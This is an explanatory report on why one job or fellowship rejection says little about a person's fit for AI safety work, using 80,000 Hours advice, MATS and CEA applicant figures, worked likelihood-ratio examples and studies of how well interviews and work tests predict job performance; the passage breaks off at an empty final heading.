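# Why single job rejections are weak evidence of fit for AI safety careers

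## The claim and the hiring it describes

AI safety is the field that works to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Far more people apply for its jobs than can get them, so most applicants get rejections, and many conclude from the first one or two that they are not suited to the work. Career advisors and hiring managers in the field mostly think that one rejection is weak evidence of how well a person would do the work, and that people who treat it as decisive may give up on careers they would have been good at.

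Much of this advice comes from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives free career advice. It belongs to effective altruism (EA), a movement concerned with how people can do the most good with their time and money. Many AI safety employers and funders have roots in the same movement, and they hire in similar ways. 80,000 Hours (2026) now concentrates on the dangers of advanced AI and offers one-to-one advising, a job board and a headhunting service for employers. An organisation with that mission wants talented people to keep applying, which is one reason to check its reassurances against hiring data.

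Alex Lawsen gives the fullest version of the argument in an interview about common career mistakes with Luisa Rodriguez, a host of the organisation's podcast. He managed the organisation's career advisors at the time. 80k After Hours released the interview on 6 September 2023 as *Alex Lawsen on avoiding 10 mistakes people make*. By then Lawsen had left for the AI governance team at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work since renamed Coefficient Giving.

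### How these employers choose

Selection usually starts with a form and a CV, which someone at the organisation reads in minutes. Applicants who pass this first screen get a work test, a timed exercise that resembles the job. Interviews come before or after the test, and some employers finish with a trial of several days. In 80,000 Hours' *High-impact roles hire differently. Here’s what you need to know*, a staff member who has hired for several of these organisations writes that nearly all of them use work tests and usually pay candidates for the time. The organisations tend to be small, many have no dedicated hiring staff, and some are filling a given position for the first time.

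The organisation's own process for hiring an advisor is typical. It consists of a short screening call, a work test of two to four hours, an interview and then a work trial of two to five days. According to 80,000 Hours' *Expression of Interest*, candidates reach the trial only if the organisation thinks it at least 50% likely to make them an offer. A candidate who cleared that bar and then failed the trial may get much the same rejection email as one who failed at the first screen, having shown the employer only a form and a CV.

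Late rejections also come after many hours of work, which may be part of why they feel so conclusive. *After one year of applying for EA jobs* lists one applicant's rejections, with the stage reached and the hours spent on each, counting preparation and half of any travel time. Applying to be chief of staff in the philosopher William MacAskill's office took 32 hours and ended after a two-day trial. An application for a research analyst post at Open Philanthropy took 22 hours and ended at a work test, and one for a job evaluating grants took 7 hours and ended after the first interview.

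### Lawsen's argument

Lawsen often heard people say they had good evidence that they would not make it in a field, because they had applied to several places and got nowhere. In the transcript that 80,000 Hours published, he first asks how many places they applied to and how far they got. Sometimes the person had applied for four roles, reached the final round for two and the round before the final for the other two, and concluded, "So clearly I can't hack it." Lawsen adds that all four roles were extremely competitive, which the person would not have mentioned. He replied that anyone who gets past the first round every time has not applied to enough things, or has not aimed high enough.

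The example is a composite, and an easy case because the applicant's record is good. Four employers compared this person with many other applicants and kept them in until late in the process. The applicant counted the four final rejections and ignored all the earlier decisions to advance them.

Lawsen's harder case is someone who has applied for five things and been rejected at the first stage every time. He would have a friend check the CV for a spelling mistake or some other stupid reason for exclusion, then tell the person to apply "a bunch more times" before concluding even that they should get more experience. His reason is that hiring is noisy, especially in its early stages. He bases this claim on his experience as an advisor and offers no figures for it.

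Lawsen also gives the example of a work test that consists of writing one long document against the clock for several hours. He had never practised that, and he says he would learn little from doing badly at it about his worth as a person, or even about how good he is at other things. Luck affects the result, so the same candidate might pass on another day. The test also measures one particular skill, which may be only part of what the job needs and may have nothing to do with other jobs. Retaking the test would reduce the effect of luck, but it would still measure only that skill.

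People who repeat these remarks tend to leave out the context. The remarks come from a part of the interview about "not trying hard enough to fail", where Lawsen complains about people who protect themselves from bad news. As a teenager, he prepared less for exams than his classmates did so that he could always believe he would have done astonishingly well with more effort. He also describes would-be writers who draft posts but hardly ever publish them, and who after two years still have no idea whether they write well. He says that in a real test, you can describe in advance the result that would make you conclude the thing is not working. Job applications come up as one way to run such a test. So he wants rejections to count eventually, and he and Rodriguez go on to discuss roughly how many it should take. He objects to people who stop the test after a handful of results and treat it as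 finished.

Rodriguez had made a similar case a few months earlier, with more personal history, in 80,000 Hours' June 2023 newsletter *How to cope with rejection in your career*. She lists nine rejections from ten PhD programmes, an internship that led to no job, and refusals from several research and grantmaking organisations. She once dropped out of an Open Philanthropy hiring round because she was so afraid of being rejected. Hiring, she writes, is "an imperfect and imprecise process everywhere", and people often get rejected for no good reason. But she also says that a rejection can show that someone needs more career capital (skills, credentials and connections) or should consider a different type of role or path. These claims are consistent if a rejection carries some information, but not much.

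The rejection that hurt her most came from 80,000 Hours itself, in 2018, after a work trial for a research role. She told Lawsen that when she applied, she had almost no experience of the kind of research the organisation did. The rejection email encouraged her to stay in the area and build some, and she took a research job at Rethink Priorities, a think tank. About a year and a half later 80,000 Hours invited her to apply again, and it made her an offer in 2020. The employer may well have been right both times. The 2018 decision did not show that she could never do the work, and it had no bearing on whether she would be a good podcast host. She also received feedback, which most rejections lack. The advice to build experience and come back is a separate piece of evidence, and a more useful one than the refusal.

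The 80,000 Hours career guide gives the same double message. *How to actually get a job* says that luck plays a huge part and that employers, deciding on very little information, make many mistakes. It also says that applying is "one of the best ways to assess your fit with a career path". Both can be true if applying once is a poor measure of fit and applying repeatedly gives a better one.

### Putting the claim in terms of odds

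In this report, fit means how well a person would do in a given type of role, allowing for ability, motivation and working conditions. 80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you* defines it similarly, as how well you expect to perform compared with the typical person in the field, "if you work at it". A type of role is a class of jobs that need similar skills, such as research engineering, policy research or operations. Selection noise is variation in hiring decisions that does not reflect differences in fit, such as that caused by a tired reader, an unlucky question or a format the candidate has never practised. The offer rate is the number of offers an employer makes divided by the number of applications it receives.

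The likelihood ratio ties these together. It is the probability of an outcome if the person is a strong fit, divided by the probability of the same outcome if the person is a weak fit. A ratio of 1 means the outcome tells you nothing, because strong and weak fits meet with it equally often. The further below 1 the ratio falls, the more the outcome counts against the person. The rule for using it is short:

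new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 60% of strong fits and 80% of weak fits fail a certain work test. Failing then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75. For a candidate who began at even odds of being a strong fit, a failure lowers the probability from 50% to about 43%, which is a real but small drop. Passing has a ratio of 0.4 / 0.2, or 2, and would raise the probability to about 67%. With these numbers, a pass shifts the estimate more than a failure does, because most candidates fail. The applicant with four late-stage rejections had also passed a series of earlier stages, but didn't count those passes as evidence.

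The candidate's odds before the test matter just as much. A candidate who began with a 20% chance of being a strong fit has about a 16% chance after failing the same test. The estimate changed very little, but the person is still probably a weak fit. "One rejection is weak evidence" therefore means that a person should lower their estimate of their fit only slightly, not that they are suited to the job. Encouraging advice tends to leave out that someone who had little reason for confidence before applying still has little reason for it after a rejection.

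Two facts could bring the ratio for a rejection close to 1. One is a low offer rate. An employer that rejects nearly everyone also rejects nearly all the strong fits, even if it judges each of them perfectly. The other is selection noise, which makes strong and weak fits look more alike to the employer. Lawsen relies on both, calling the four roles "hyper-competitive" and the early stages noisy. The two premises need different evidence.

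### When the rejection is for an advising call

Some people draw the same inference when 80,000 Hours turns them down for a free advising call, reasoning that if even the career advisors are not interested, they must have no prospects. In *We’re the 80,000 Hours Career Advising team*, a September 2023 Q&A on the EA Forum, Abigail Hoskin told readers not to read too much into a rejection. She wrote that the team declines people for many reasons, and that a first-year student may get more from reading the free career guide than from half an hour with an advisor. People can apply again after six months, and she had spoken to many who got a call only on a later attempt.

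Huon Porteous, another of the advisors, who now runs the advising team, did not get a call when he was organising a university group. He wrote that reviewing applications is hard and that the team makes mistakes. More recently, he said that the team sets a higher bar for applicants whose main interest is not AI, so some refusals will reflect the problem an applicant chose rather than anything else about them.

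The 80,000 Hours advising team selects the people a conversation would help most, while an employer selects whoever would do the job best. The team also decides from a short form, without a work test, so the likelihood ratio for one kind of decision does not carry over to the other. Ability still has some bearing on the team's choice, since 80,000 Hours gives priority to people whose careers it thinks it can make much more valuable. But a capable person who already has a good plan may gain little from talking to an advisor.

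### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The claim that one rejection is weak evidence needs to specify what it is evidence about. On the narrowest reading, it concerns the type of role, so that a rejection from a research engineering team is weak evidence of whether the person would do well as a research engineer. This version is the one in dispute, because the employer was trying to measure exactly that. How well the employer succeeded depends on offer rates and on how accurately employers judge candidates.

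A broader claim is that the rejection is weak evidence about the person's prospects in AI safety work as a whole. This is easier to defend, because the field also needs policy researchers, operations staff, managers and writers, and a coding test measures little of what they do. But Lawsen grants that abilities correlate, so that an amazing physicist would probably make a better theoretical chemist than the average person. By the same reasoning, a bad result in one technical role is mild evidence against fit for similar ones. Some rejections have led directly to other jobs. The staff member who wrote about hiring for 80,000 Hours failed to get a post at Open Philanthropy in 2018, but the funder passed the application to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which hired them. Stories like this come from people who ended up with jobs, so they show that this happens but not how often.

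The broadest claim is that a rejection is weak evidence about someone's ability to do good at all. Even overwhelming evidence of poor fit for AI safety would show almost nothing about that ability, since other problems need people too and money earned elsewhere can pay for the work. Lawsen describes people who correctly rule themselves out of technical research and then conclude that they "suck". Their mistake is generalizing from technical research to their ability to do good, and a hundred more applications would not correct it. There are many ways to do good, but someone deciding whether to send another research engineering application needs to know about the narrowest claim.

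## What one rejection shows when nearly everyone is rejected

Suppose an employer can see exactly how well each applicant would do the job. It has one post and 100 applicants, 30 of whom are strong fits. It hires the best applicant and rejects the other 99, 29 of whom are strong fits. For an applicant who knows only that they were rejected, the chance of being a strong fit has fallen from 30% to 29.3%. These numbers are invented, but selection noise played no part in the result because the employer made no mistakes.

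The likelihood ratio for such a rejection is easy to work out. If there is one post and k of the applicants are strong fits, each of them has, as far as they can tell beforehand, a 1 in k chance of being the best. A strong fit gets a rejection with probability 1 − 1/k, and a weak fit gets one for certain, so:

likelihood ratio of a rejection = 1 − 1/k

The ratio is 0.97 with 30 strong fits, 0.8 with five and 0.5 with two. With only one it is zero, because the employer hires that person and everyone else must be a weak fit. The number of weak applicants does not affect the ratio. If a post has 1,000 applicants and only two are strong fits, the offer rate is tiny, but a rejection still halves an applicant's odds of being a strong fit. A rejection is therefore uninformative only if there are many strong candidates for each post, which a low offer rate does not guarantee.

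### How many people apply

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports the EA movement, has released some of the fullest figures. Between January 2021 and April 2022 it recruited for seven core roles, which drew an average of 53.7 applications each. It made two offers for one role, none for another and one for each of the rest, so its offer rate was about 1.9%. CEA first reported 2.4%, which left out the role it had failed to fill. Both rates include incomplete applications and ones full of spelling mistakes. Its engineering round had 85 applicants. Eight got through the initial sift, an interview and a trial task, and CEA hired three people, or about 3.5% of applicants.

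More recent figures are available for AI safety fellowships, which are fixed-term research placements with a mentor. MATS, one of the best known, made offers to 126 of its 2,203 applicants for summer 2026, or 5.7%, according to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?* For summer 2025, MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports 1,454 completed applications, and its *Summer 2025* page reports 98 fellows. MATS therefore took 6.7% of those who completed an application, or 4.3% if the count includes people who entered the first stage but never finished the process.

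MATS accepted a third of its applicants in summer 2022. Applications then grew roughly twentyfold in three years, and Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes admission as now nearly as competitive as Harvard's. An equally able applicant would probably have had a much better chance in 2022, so a rejection was stronger evidence about fit then than it is now.

Acceptance rates at other fellowships vary a lot. Pivotal, which runs a nine-week programme in London, said in 2026 that it typically accepts around 3% of applicants and that similar programmes accept 1–5%. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025), an applicant's account of several admissions rounds, gives a rate of around 18% for one recent cohort at SPAR, a part-time research programme, though the rate depended heavily on the project.

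For ordinary jobs, most of the available figures count applicants but not offers. Siobhan Ball (2025), in *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?*, described applying for about 25 EA roles since January of that year. Most drew 300 to 400 applicants, and one at Open Philanthropy drew more than 1,200. A staff member at 80,000 Hours replied that five hiring rounds they had run there drew 91 to 137 applicants each. If each of those five rounds led to one offer, the offer rate was about 0.9%. One offer among 350 applicants would be about 0.3%. One AI safety organisation reported 670 applications for one special projects job.

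Calum Richards, a recruiter at the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote in *AMA with recruiters at impact-focused orgs* (2025), a Q&A on the EA Forum, that if a person has a 1% chance of getting any particular job, 20 or more rejections "shouldn’t be intellectually dismaying at all", however discouraging they feel. If the chances are independent, that person has about an 82% chance (0.99^20) of being rejected from 20 jobs in a row.

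Richards added that 1% is probably too high, because more than 100 applicants look plausibly qualified at the first review for most of the jobs he handles. This count is more useful than a raw offer rate because it excludes the hopeless applications, which brings it closer to the k in the formula. But it is still a judgement based on written applications, and some of those applicants would turn out to be weak fits.

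### Why the stage matters

Real employers reject people at several stages, and applicants usually know roughly which stage they reached. Another invented example shows how much the stage matters. Suppose an applicant starts with a 30% chance of being a strong fit. Strong fits pass the first screen 50% of the time and weak fits 15% of the time. Over the whole process, 4% of strong fits and 0.5% of weak fits get an offer.

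The starting odds are 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43. If the applicant knows only that a rejection came at some point, the steps are:

- Chance of a rejection for a strong fit: 100% − 4% = 96%
- Chance of a rejection for a weak fit: 100% − 0.5% = 99.5%
- Likelihood ratio: 0.96 / 0.995 = 0.965
- New odds: 0.43 × 0.965 = 0.41, which is a probability of about 29%

If the rejection came at the first screen:

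- Chance for a strong fit: 100% − 50% = 50%
- Chance for a weak fit: 100% − 15% = 85%
- Likelihood ratio: 0.50 / 0.85 = 0.59
- New odds: 0.43 × 0.59 = 0.25, or about 20%

If the applicant passed the first screen and got a rejection later:

- Chance for a strong fit: 50% − 4% = 46%
- Chance for a weak fit: 15% − 0.5% = 14.5%
- Likelihood ratio: 0.46 / 0.145 = 3.17
- New odds: 0.43 × 3.17 = 1.36, or about 58%

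It may be easier to picture 2,000 such applicants, 600 of them strong fits, applying for various posts of this kind.

| Outcome | Strong fits | Weak fits | Share who are strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection at the first screen | 300 | 1,190 | 20% |
| Rejection at a later stage | 276 | 203 | 58% |
| Offer | 24 | 7 | 77% |

A person rejected at a later stage ends up with nearly twice the estimate they began with. Passing the screen raised the estimate from 30% to about 59%, and the later rejection lowered it by only about one percentage point. This is why Lawsen was unimpressed by the person who gave up after four late rejections. In this example, the stage matters far more than the rejection itself, since knowing only that someone was rejected moved the estimate by less than a point.

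The size of the effect depends on how well the first screen separates strong fits from weak ones. If weak fits passed it 40% of the time instead of 15%, a rejection there would lower the estimate only to about 26%, and a rejection at a later stage would raise it only to about 33%.

Some stages also let nearly everyone through. At MATS in 2026, a language model screened the first-stage applications and 90% passed. Even if every strong fit passed, passing could raise a 30% estimate that an applicant was a strong fit only to about 33%. Reaching the last stage, as 36.5% of applicants did, was stronger evidence. In an engineering interview at CEA, 45 of 48 candidates passed, so passing was weak evidence of fit. Applicants can better judge what a pass shows by finding out how many others passed.

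Dee Kathuria, who recruits for Open Philanthropy, wrote in the same Q&A that the later a rejection came in her own job search, the more she learned about her fit, though the signal was noisy and she had to interpret much of it herself. This is compatible with the example, because a late rejection follows a work test or an interview, so the candidate already knows which questions went badly. The rejection itself may add little to what the candidate learned from the test or interview.

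Rejection letters could be more informative than they usually are. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) compares letters from more than 20 organisations and finds that many send every rejected applicant the same letter, however close they came. Among the few exceptions, MATS varies its letters by stage, and the Lateral Workshop programme tells its top unsuccessful applicants that they were near the top. The post calls these applicants "near misses", meaning they would have been a good fit but there was no room.

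### Do raw offer rates mislead?

Some people who hire for these jobs think offer rates make the jobs look harder to get than they are. A former employee of METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, once offered to pay for anyone to fly out for an interview, regardless of work history, if they scored well on one of the benchmarks METR gives to AI models. Many people had said they wanted to work there, but nobody took up the offer. The former employee advised ignoring rejection rates and looking at what a job requires, since by rejection rate Walmart is far more selective than an AI safety employer that turns away 80% of its applicants. The story shows that many people who say they want a job won't do a hard test to get it, but it doesn't show how anyone who took the test would have fared.

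Similarly, CEA's product manager job drew 52 applicants in its first round and 113 in a later one, after the advert appeared on job boards outside EA. A CEA staff member said that the hiring bar had hardly changed. With one offer in each round, the offer rate would have halved, though a strong candidate may have faced much the same competition. Making it easier to apply could have the same effect. MATS shortened its form for summer 2026 so that most people could finish in one or two hours, and completed applications rose from 1,296 to 2,210. Other things could explain the rise, but the shorter form probably brought in some people who would not otherwise have applied.

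So a strong candidate's chance may be well above the average, and this matters because a rejection becomes stronger evidence as that chance rises. Keep the 30% starting estimate and the 0.5% chance for weak fits, and change only the chance for strong fits:

| Strong fit's chance of an offer | Likelihood ratio of a rejection | 30% falls to |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.96 | 29% |
| 10% | 0.90 | 28% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 24% |
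| 50% | 0.50 | 18% |

People who think they are much better than the typical applicant should take a rejection more seriously than the typical applicant would, because an offer was fairly likely if they were right about themselves. Similarly, Richards's 20 rejections are unsurprising if each application had a 1% chance of success, but someone with a 10% chance per application would have only about a 12% chance of being rejected all 20 times.

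The objection has a limit, though, because applicants' chances of getting a single offer can't add up to more than 100%, so at most five people can have a 20% chance. A commenter replying to Ball claimed that over 800 of the 1,200 applications for the Open Philanthropy job were nonsense or very low effort, but didn't say how they knew. If that is right and there was one opening, removing those 800 raises the average chance of the remaining 400 from 0.08% to 0.25%, which is still very low. A rejection from a job that popular would remain weak evidence unless nearly all of the 400 were weak fits too.

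Nick (2026) complained in *80,000 Hours says we need more people* that every new role seems to attract hundreds of people with elite credentials. Conor Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, replied that applicants often have great credentials but still aren't quite a fit, because the roles need a particular set of skills and a lot of background knowledge of EA or AI safety. If Barnes is right, an applicant who estimates k by counting rivals with impressive credentials will overestimate it and treat a rejection as weaker evidence than it is.

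How much a MATS rejection shows depends on which applicants count as strong fits. The average applicant in 2026 had a 5.7% chance of an offer. The chance was 16% for the 804 who reached the last stage, and 67% for the 189 whom at least one group of mentors put on its ranked list. MATS (2026) found that people with the lowest scores at the last stage almost never got onto a list. Suppose an applicant starts with a 30% estimate that they are a strong fit. If all those who reached the last stage were strong fits, and nobody else was, a rejection would lower that estimate to about 27%. If only the people on the lists were strong fits, the estimate would fall to 12.5%, which is a serious drop. The true figure is probably between the two, since mentors with a few places to fill have little reason to list every good applicant. How many good applicants they left off depends partly on how well they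 judge people.

Competition can't explain a rejection when the employer hires nobody. CEA left one of its seven core roles unfilled, and some AI safety fellowships take fewer people than they have room for. This seems to be common in animal welfare too. Animal Advocacy Careers, which advertises jobs in that field, told Ball that employers had reposted 18% of the roughly 380 high-impact roles it listed between 2021 and 2024, compared with 2.5% of the others. Employers also repost jobs for other reasons, such as a new hire leaving early. But if an employer keeps looking after rejecting a candidate, it probably decided that the candidate didn't meet its standard, regardless of who else applied. That candidate should lower their estimate of their fit more than someone who lost to another applicant.

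## How accurately employers judge candidates

That last piece of advice assumes the employer judged the candidate correctly. Lawsen's second premise is that employers often misjudge candidates, especially early in the process. But people who call hiring noisy may mean several things, and a rejected applicant should respond differently to each.

Some rejections are random errors caused by a tired interviewer or an unlucky question. Lawrence Chan (2023), in *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, mentions a very qualified candidate whom an employer immediately rejected because of a clerical error and later hired for the same job. A candidate rejected through this kind of bad luck can reasonably hope that the same application will do better with another employer.

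Other applicants are able but present themselves badly. Calum Richards, the GiveWell recruiter, described in *AMA with recruiters at impact-focused orgs* how an organisation turned him down at the first screen because his short answers showed too little commitment to effective altruism (EA). He had been involved in EA for nearly a decade but hadn't known he needed to say so, and he learned the reason for the rejection a year later. JJ Hepburn argues in *The Application is not the Applicant* that the employer has rejected the application, not the person. After one hiring round, Hepburn's organisation offered to talk to everyone who hadn't reached an interview. Some of them would easily have been among the top few candidates if their applications had represented them better. It makes sense for people in this position to rewrite the application before sending it elsewhere, because the next reader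 will see the same gaps.

An employer can also judge correctly that a candidate lacks something that few other employers need. Richards said that GiveWell might turn someone down for a research role over a "specific, weird professional trait" that matters in its working environment and is hard to train. That candidate could apply to other research organisations without changing anything, but would probably fail again at GiveWell. GiveWell's decision would be correct but would show little about the candidate's fit for research in general, so it is still selection noise for someone asking about a type of role.

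Hepburn also gives a reason to expect more mistaken rejections than mistaken offers. A bad hire does visible damage, while an employer that turns away a good candidate usually doesn't find out. Reviewers also have more applications than they have time to review, so they look for reasons to reject.

### Why evaluations mislead, according to Chan

Chan was a researcher on the Alignment Research Center's evaluations team, which later became METR. He had met people who gave up on AI safety after a rejection from MATS or from a programme at Redwood Research, another safety organisation. Others had become too scared to apply for any technical job after one bad conversation with a top researcher.

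Chan argues mainly that evaluators see very little of a person. Even a work test or a day of interviews gives them just a few hours of material. In the first round of admissions to Berkeley's AI PhD programme, reviewers are expected to spend about ten minutes on each application. Motivation, project management and the ability to choose good research questions hardly show up on paper. Grades and publications are visible, but Chan considers them fairly weak indicators of success in research. Interviews can also mislead, since some people interview much better than they work, and Chan interviews badly at 7 or 8 in the morning.

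Researchers learn even less about a newcomer from meeting them at a conference or party. These meetings last minutes, and the newcomer's looks, reputation and charm affect the impression they make. A researcher may also be unimpressed by an idea because the newcomer explained it badly. Chan adds that when a senior researcher tells someone they probably won't be a great researcher, they may just mean that few people become one, which the listener already knew.

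Chan accepts that doing badly in a job is stronger evidence than a rejection, but he thinks people overrate this evidence too, because similar jobs can need different skills. A good research engineer at the AI company Anthropic might struggle at Redwood. Illness, a poor manager or a clash with colleagues can also spoil someone's work, and an employer may lay people off because it is short of money. People can also improve, and Chan knows many who went from little background in mathematics or computer science to original research within a few years, mostly by teaching themselves.

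He trusts people's judgements of themselves the least. People know all their own failures but few of other people's, and they tend to discount whatever comes easily to them. Many never apply for jobs they are clearly qualified for, so no employer can correct them.

### Careers that began with rejections

An organiser at a 2015 workshop told Chan he was probably not good enough at mathematics to contribute to AI safety. OpenAI rejected him for internships in 2017 and 2018 without an interview, and reviewers harshly criticised the first draft of his first paper. He was depressed for much of 2020 and 2021 and took leave from his PhD. By 2023 he had worked on more than five papers he was proud of in a year, and had received offers from other AI labs.

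Beth Barnes, who ran the evaluations team, had a harder time. She spent most of a research internship stuck on a bug she had introduced herself, and concluded that she was a poor fit for technical research. No big technology company ever interviewed her for an internship. An AI lab offered her a very junior job as an operations assistant instead of renewing her fixed-term role. She also describes two occasions when a manager chose not to keep working with her.

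Success stories like these can't show how often people do well after bad evaluations. Suppose 1,000 people get similar rejections and 990 of them are weak fits. The rejections would be right 99% of the time, but the other ten people could still write testimonies like these. Chan concludes only that a few negative evaluations don't rule out a career in AI safety research.

Some of these rejections may also have been correct at the time, like the one Rodriguez got from 80,000 Hours in 2018. Barnes says she became a better programmer by working with simple tools she understood, and that she gained confidence when she coded alongside people with strong reputations and found she wasn't much slower. Scott Emmons, a PhD student who also contributed to Chan's post, was rejected for an internship at the Berkeley centre where he later did his doctorate, and in the final round at a trading firm. He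 says he doesn't shine at solving problems on the spot. That is a stable weakness, so he would probably do badly in another interview of the same kind, although the weakness may matter little in research.

Barnes's experience as a manager is better evidence of noise, because it doesn't depend on how her own career turned out. She has felt very uncertain about most of her hiring decisions, even after extended work trials. She wants to know how fast a person will improve, which is harder to assess than what they can already do. How well people did in a trial also seemed to depend heavily on whether they worked from the office and how much attention she gave them.

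### Sixty first impressions

An anonymous senior researcher who contributed to Chan's post tried to measure the error. They listed 60 junior people they had met before 2021, all already motivated by AI safety. The researcher rated how promising each had seemed at the time and how promising each seemed now, often after looking up what the person had done since.

On a ten-point scale, the average change was 0.05, so the first impressions were neither too harsh nor too generous overall. The standard deviation of the changes was 1.37. If the changes followed a bell curve, about a third of the people moved up or down by more than that, which is a large change because most of the ratings fell between 5 and 8. The two people the researcher now rated highest had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

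The researcher reconstructed the earlier ratings from memory, and for that reason did not take the result too seriously. Knowing how someone's career went can bias the memory of a first meeting, which would make first impressions look more accurate than they were. On the other hand, surprising cases may be easier to remember, which would make them look less accurate. Some of the 60 will also have improved since the meeting, so their first ratings may have been right. A single conversation is also a much weaker test than a full hiring process, so the figures are better evidence about snubs at conferences than about rejections after a work test.

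### What research on hiring has measured

Psychologists have measured the correlation between candidates' scores in selection and their later job performance. A correlation of 0 means the scores don't predict performance at all, and 1 means they predict it perfectly. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, re-examined decades of these studies and concluded that earlier reviews had overestimated the accuracy of selection.

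The problem was a statistical correction. If an employer hires only people who did well on a test, their scores are all similar, and the test looks less useful than it would among all applicants. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation upwards. But about 80% of the studies tested existing employees, whom the employer had usually chosen by other means, so their scores were not much more alike than those of applicants. Earlier reviews applied large adjustments to these studies anyway. A follow-up paper, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), compares the old and new estimates. The correlation for work samples, which resemble work tests, fell from 0.54 to 0.33. Structured interviews, in which every candidate gets the same planned questions, fell from 0.51 to 0.42, and unstructured ones from 0.38 to 0.19. Some critics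 reply that the adjustment can matter for existing employees too, in which case the true figures would be somewhat higher.

A correlation of 0.42 is hard to picture. Dunlap, in *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations*, converts it into the chance that the higher scorer of two randomly chosen people will also do the job better. For a correlation r, and with both measures following bell curves, the formula is:

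chance = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

For a structured interview, this gives 64%, compared with 50% for guessing. The employer would rank more than a third of such pairs in the wrong order.

The same assumptions give a likelihood ratio for failing. In the table below, the correlations in the first four rows are Sackett and colleagues' estimates. The rest is an illustration, assuming that the best 30% of applicants are strong fits and that the employer passes the top-scoring 20%.

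| Method | Correlation | Higher scorer of two does better | Likelihood ratio of failing | 30% falls to, after failing | 30% rises to, after passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 56% | 0.89 | 28% | 40% |
| Work sample | 0.33 | 61% | 0.81 | 26% | 47% |
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 64% | 0.75 | 24% | 53% |
| Six methods combined | 0.61 | 71% | 0.63 | 21% | 65% |
| Perfect measure | 1.00 | 100% | 0.33 | 12.5% | 100% |

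Failing one work test or interview of average quality should therefore lower an applicant's estimated chance of being a strong fit by a few percentage points. Even if the measure were perfect, a rejected applicant would still have a 12.5% chance of being a strong fit, because the employer has room for only two-thirds of the strong fits. AI safety employers usually combine a work test with interviews, so a decision at the end of the process should be more accurate than the rows for single methods suggest. But the six methods in the table include questionnaires and ability tests that many of these employers don't use.

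Averages also hide large differences between employers. Sackett and colleagues recommend thinking of the figure for structured interviews as 0.42 "plus or minus .24". A rejection after a carefully designed interview can therefore mean much more than one after a careless interview. These studies also cover many kinds of jobs, few of which resemble AI safety research.

*Selection tests work better than we think they do* (Foster, Steel and colleagues, 2024) argues that such correlations understate how well employers choose. Most of the studies measure performance by managers' ratings, and only 20–30% of the variation in those ratings comes from differences between the employees. Much of the rest comes from the managers, some of whom are stricter than others, and no test can predict that before a candidate has met the manager. Sackett and colleagues had already corrected for some of this. If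 differences between employees account for 25% of the variation, as Foster and colleagues suggest, a fuller correction would raise the 0.33 for work samples to about 0.51 and the 0.42 for structured interviews to about 0.65. Failing a structured interview would then lower a 30% estimate to about 21%, which is a bigger drop than in the table but still far from conclusive.

Highhouse and Brooks point out in *Interpreting the magnitude of predictor effect sizes* that performance also depends on events after the hire that no employer could foresee. They consider work samples and structured interviews strong predictors by the standards of research on behaviour. For an employer choosing among hundreds of people, a method can be well worth using even if it gives the wrong result for many of them.

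Comparing two interviewers' ratings of the same candidate gives a more direct measure of random error. *Employment Interview Reliability*, an analysis of 125 such results covering more than 32,000 people, found a correlation of 0.74 between interviewers on the same panel, but only 0.44 between interviewers who met the candidate separately. Panel members hear the same answers, while separate interviewers may ask different questions and see the candidate on a better or worse day. With a correlation of 0.44, if two separate interviewers each passed their top 20%, only about 40% of the people who passed with one would also pass with the other. Some of that disagreement may come from interviewers looking for different things, but much of it is probably luck.

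### Experienced engineers who failed

In CEA's engineering round, candidates with a lot of experience, some of it at prestigious companies, often failed, while some with little experience or formal education succeeded. This might look like evidence of error. CEA found that an extra year of experience made almost no difference to an applicant's odds of passing the initial sift. More experienced people did slightly worse in the trial task, but only 35 people took it and the difference could easily have been chance. Seven of the applicants had worked at one of the largest technology companies, far too few to show whether that helped.

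None of this shows that CEA chose badly. Sackett and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between years of experience and job performance. If experience is also a weak predictor of programming skill, a perfectly accurate task would produce the same pattern. A task that passed people at random would produce it too. The results suggest that applicants shouldn't rule themselves out because others have longer CVs. But experienced engineers who failed can't conclude from their CVs alone that the task misjudged them.

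### A rejected candidate who agreed with the employers

Marius Hobbhahn thinks hiring in AI safety works fairly well. In *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market* (2023), he describes applying to several organisations in late summer 2022, during his PhD in machine learning. He estimated a 5–20% chance of an offer from each and about a 50% chance of at least one. He reached the final stages several times but got no offers. He often knew the person who got the offer, and each time he concluded that they were clearly a better fit and that the organisation "chose correctly".

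Hobbhahn later founded Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, and ran about 70 to 100 interviews there in a year. He was surprised by how well he could judge people in a short time. He says a good question quickly reveals the limits of a candidate's knowledge, and that it is very hard to pass for a good machine learning engineer for an hour without being one. Performance varies from day to day, but he thinks it varies much less than skill does between people.

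This is a serious challenge to the idea that late rejections are mostly luck. Hobbhahn had been rejected, so he had a strong motive to think the employers were wrong, but he didn't. However, his evidence concerns which finalist was best, and an employer can get that right while rejecting several people who would have done the job well. He also noticed that rejections tended to follow interviews he thought had gone badly. That shows he and the interviewers agreed about how the interviews went, but not that the interviews predicted how well he would have done the job. Hobbhahn says that a rejection may not mean much, since employers have only a CV and 3 to 10 hours of interviews to go on.

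Hobbhahn's original post told people who didn't get an interview that they clearly weren't ready. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who mentors for MATS, objected that screening CVs is "a super noisy process" that favours people with recognisable credentials. Nanda sets his own MATS applicants a ten-hour task, and says the difference between what he learns from it and from a CV is "like night and day". He accepts many people who look mediocre on paper and turns down others who look impressive. Hobbhahn changed the line to say they might not be ready. So the two largely agree about the first screen, and Hobbhahn's confidence applies mainly to the later stages, where employers have seen people work or answer technical questions.

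### The missing test

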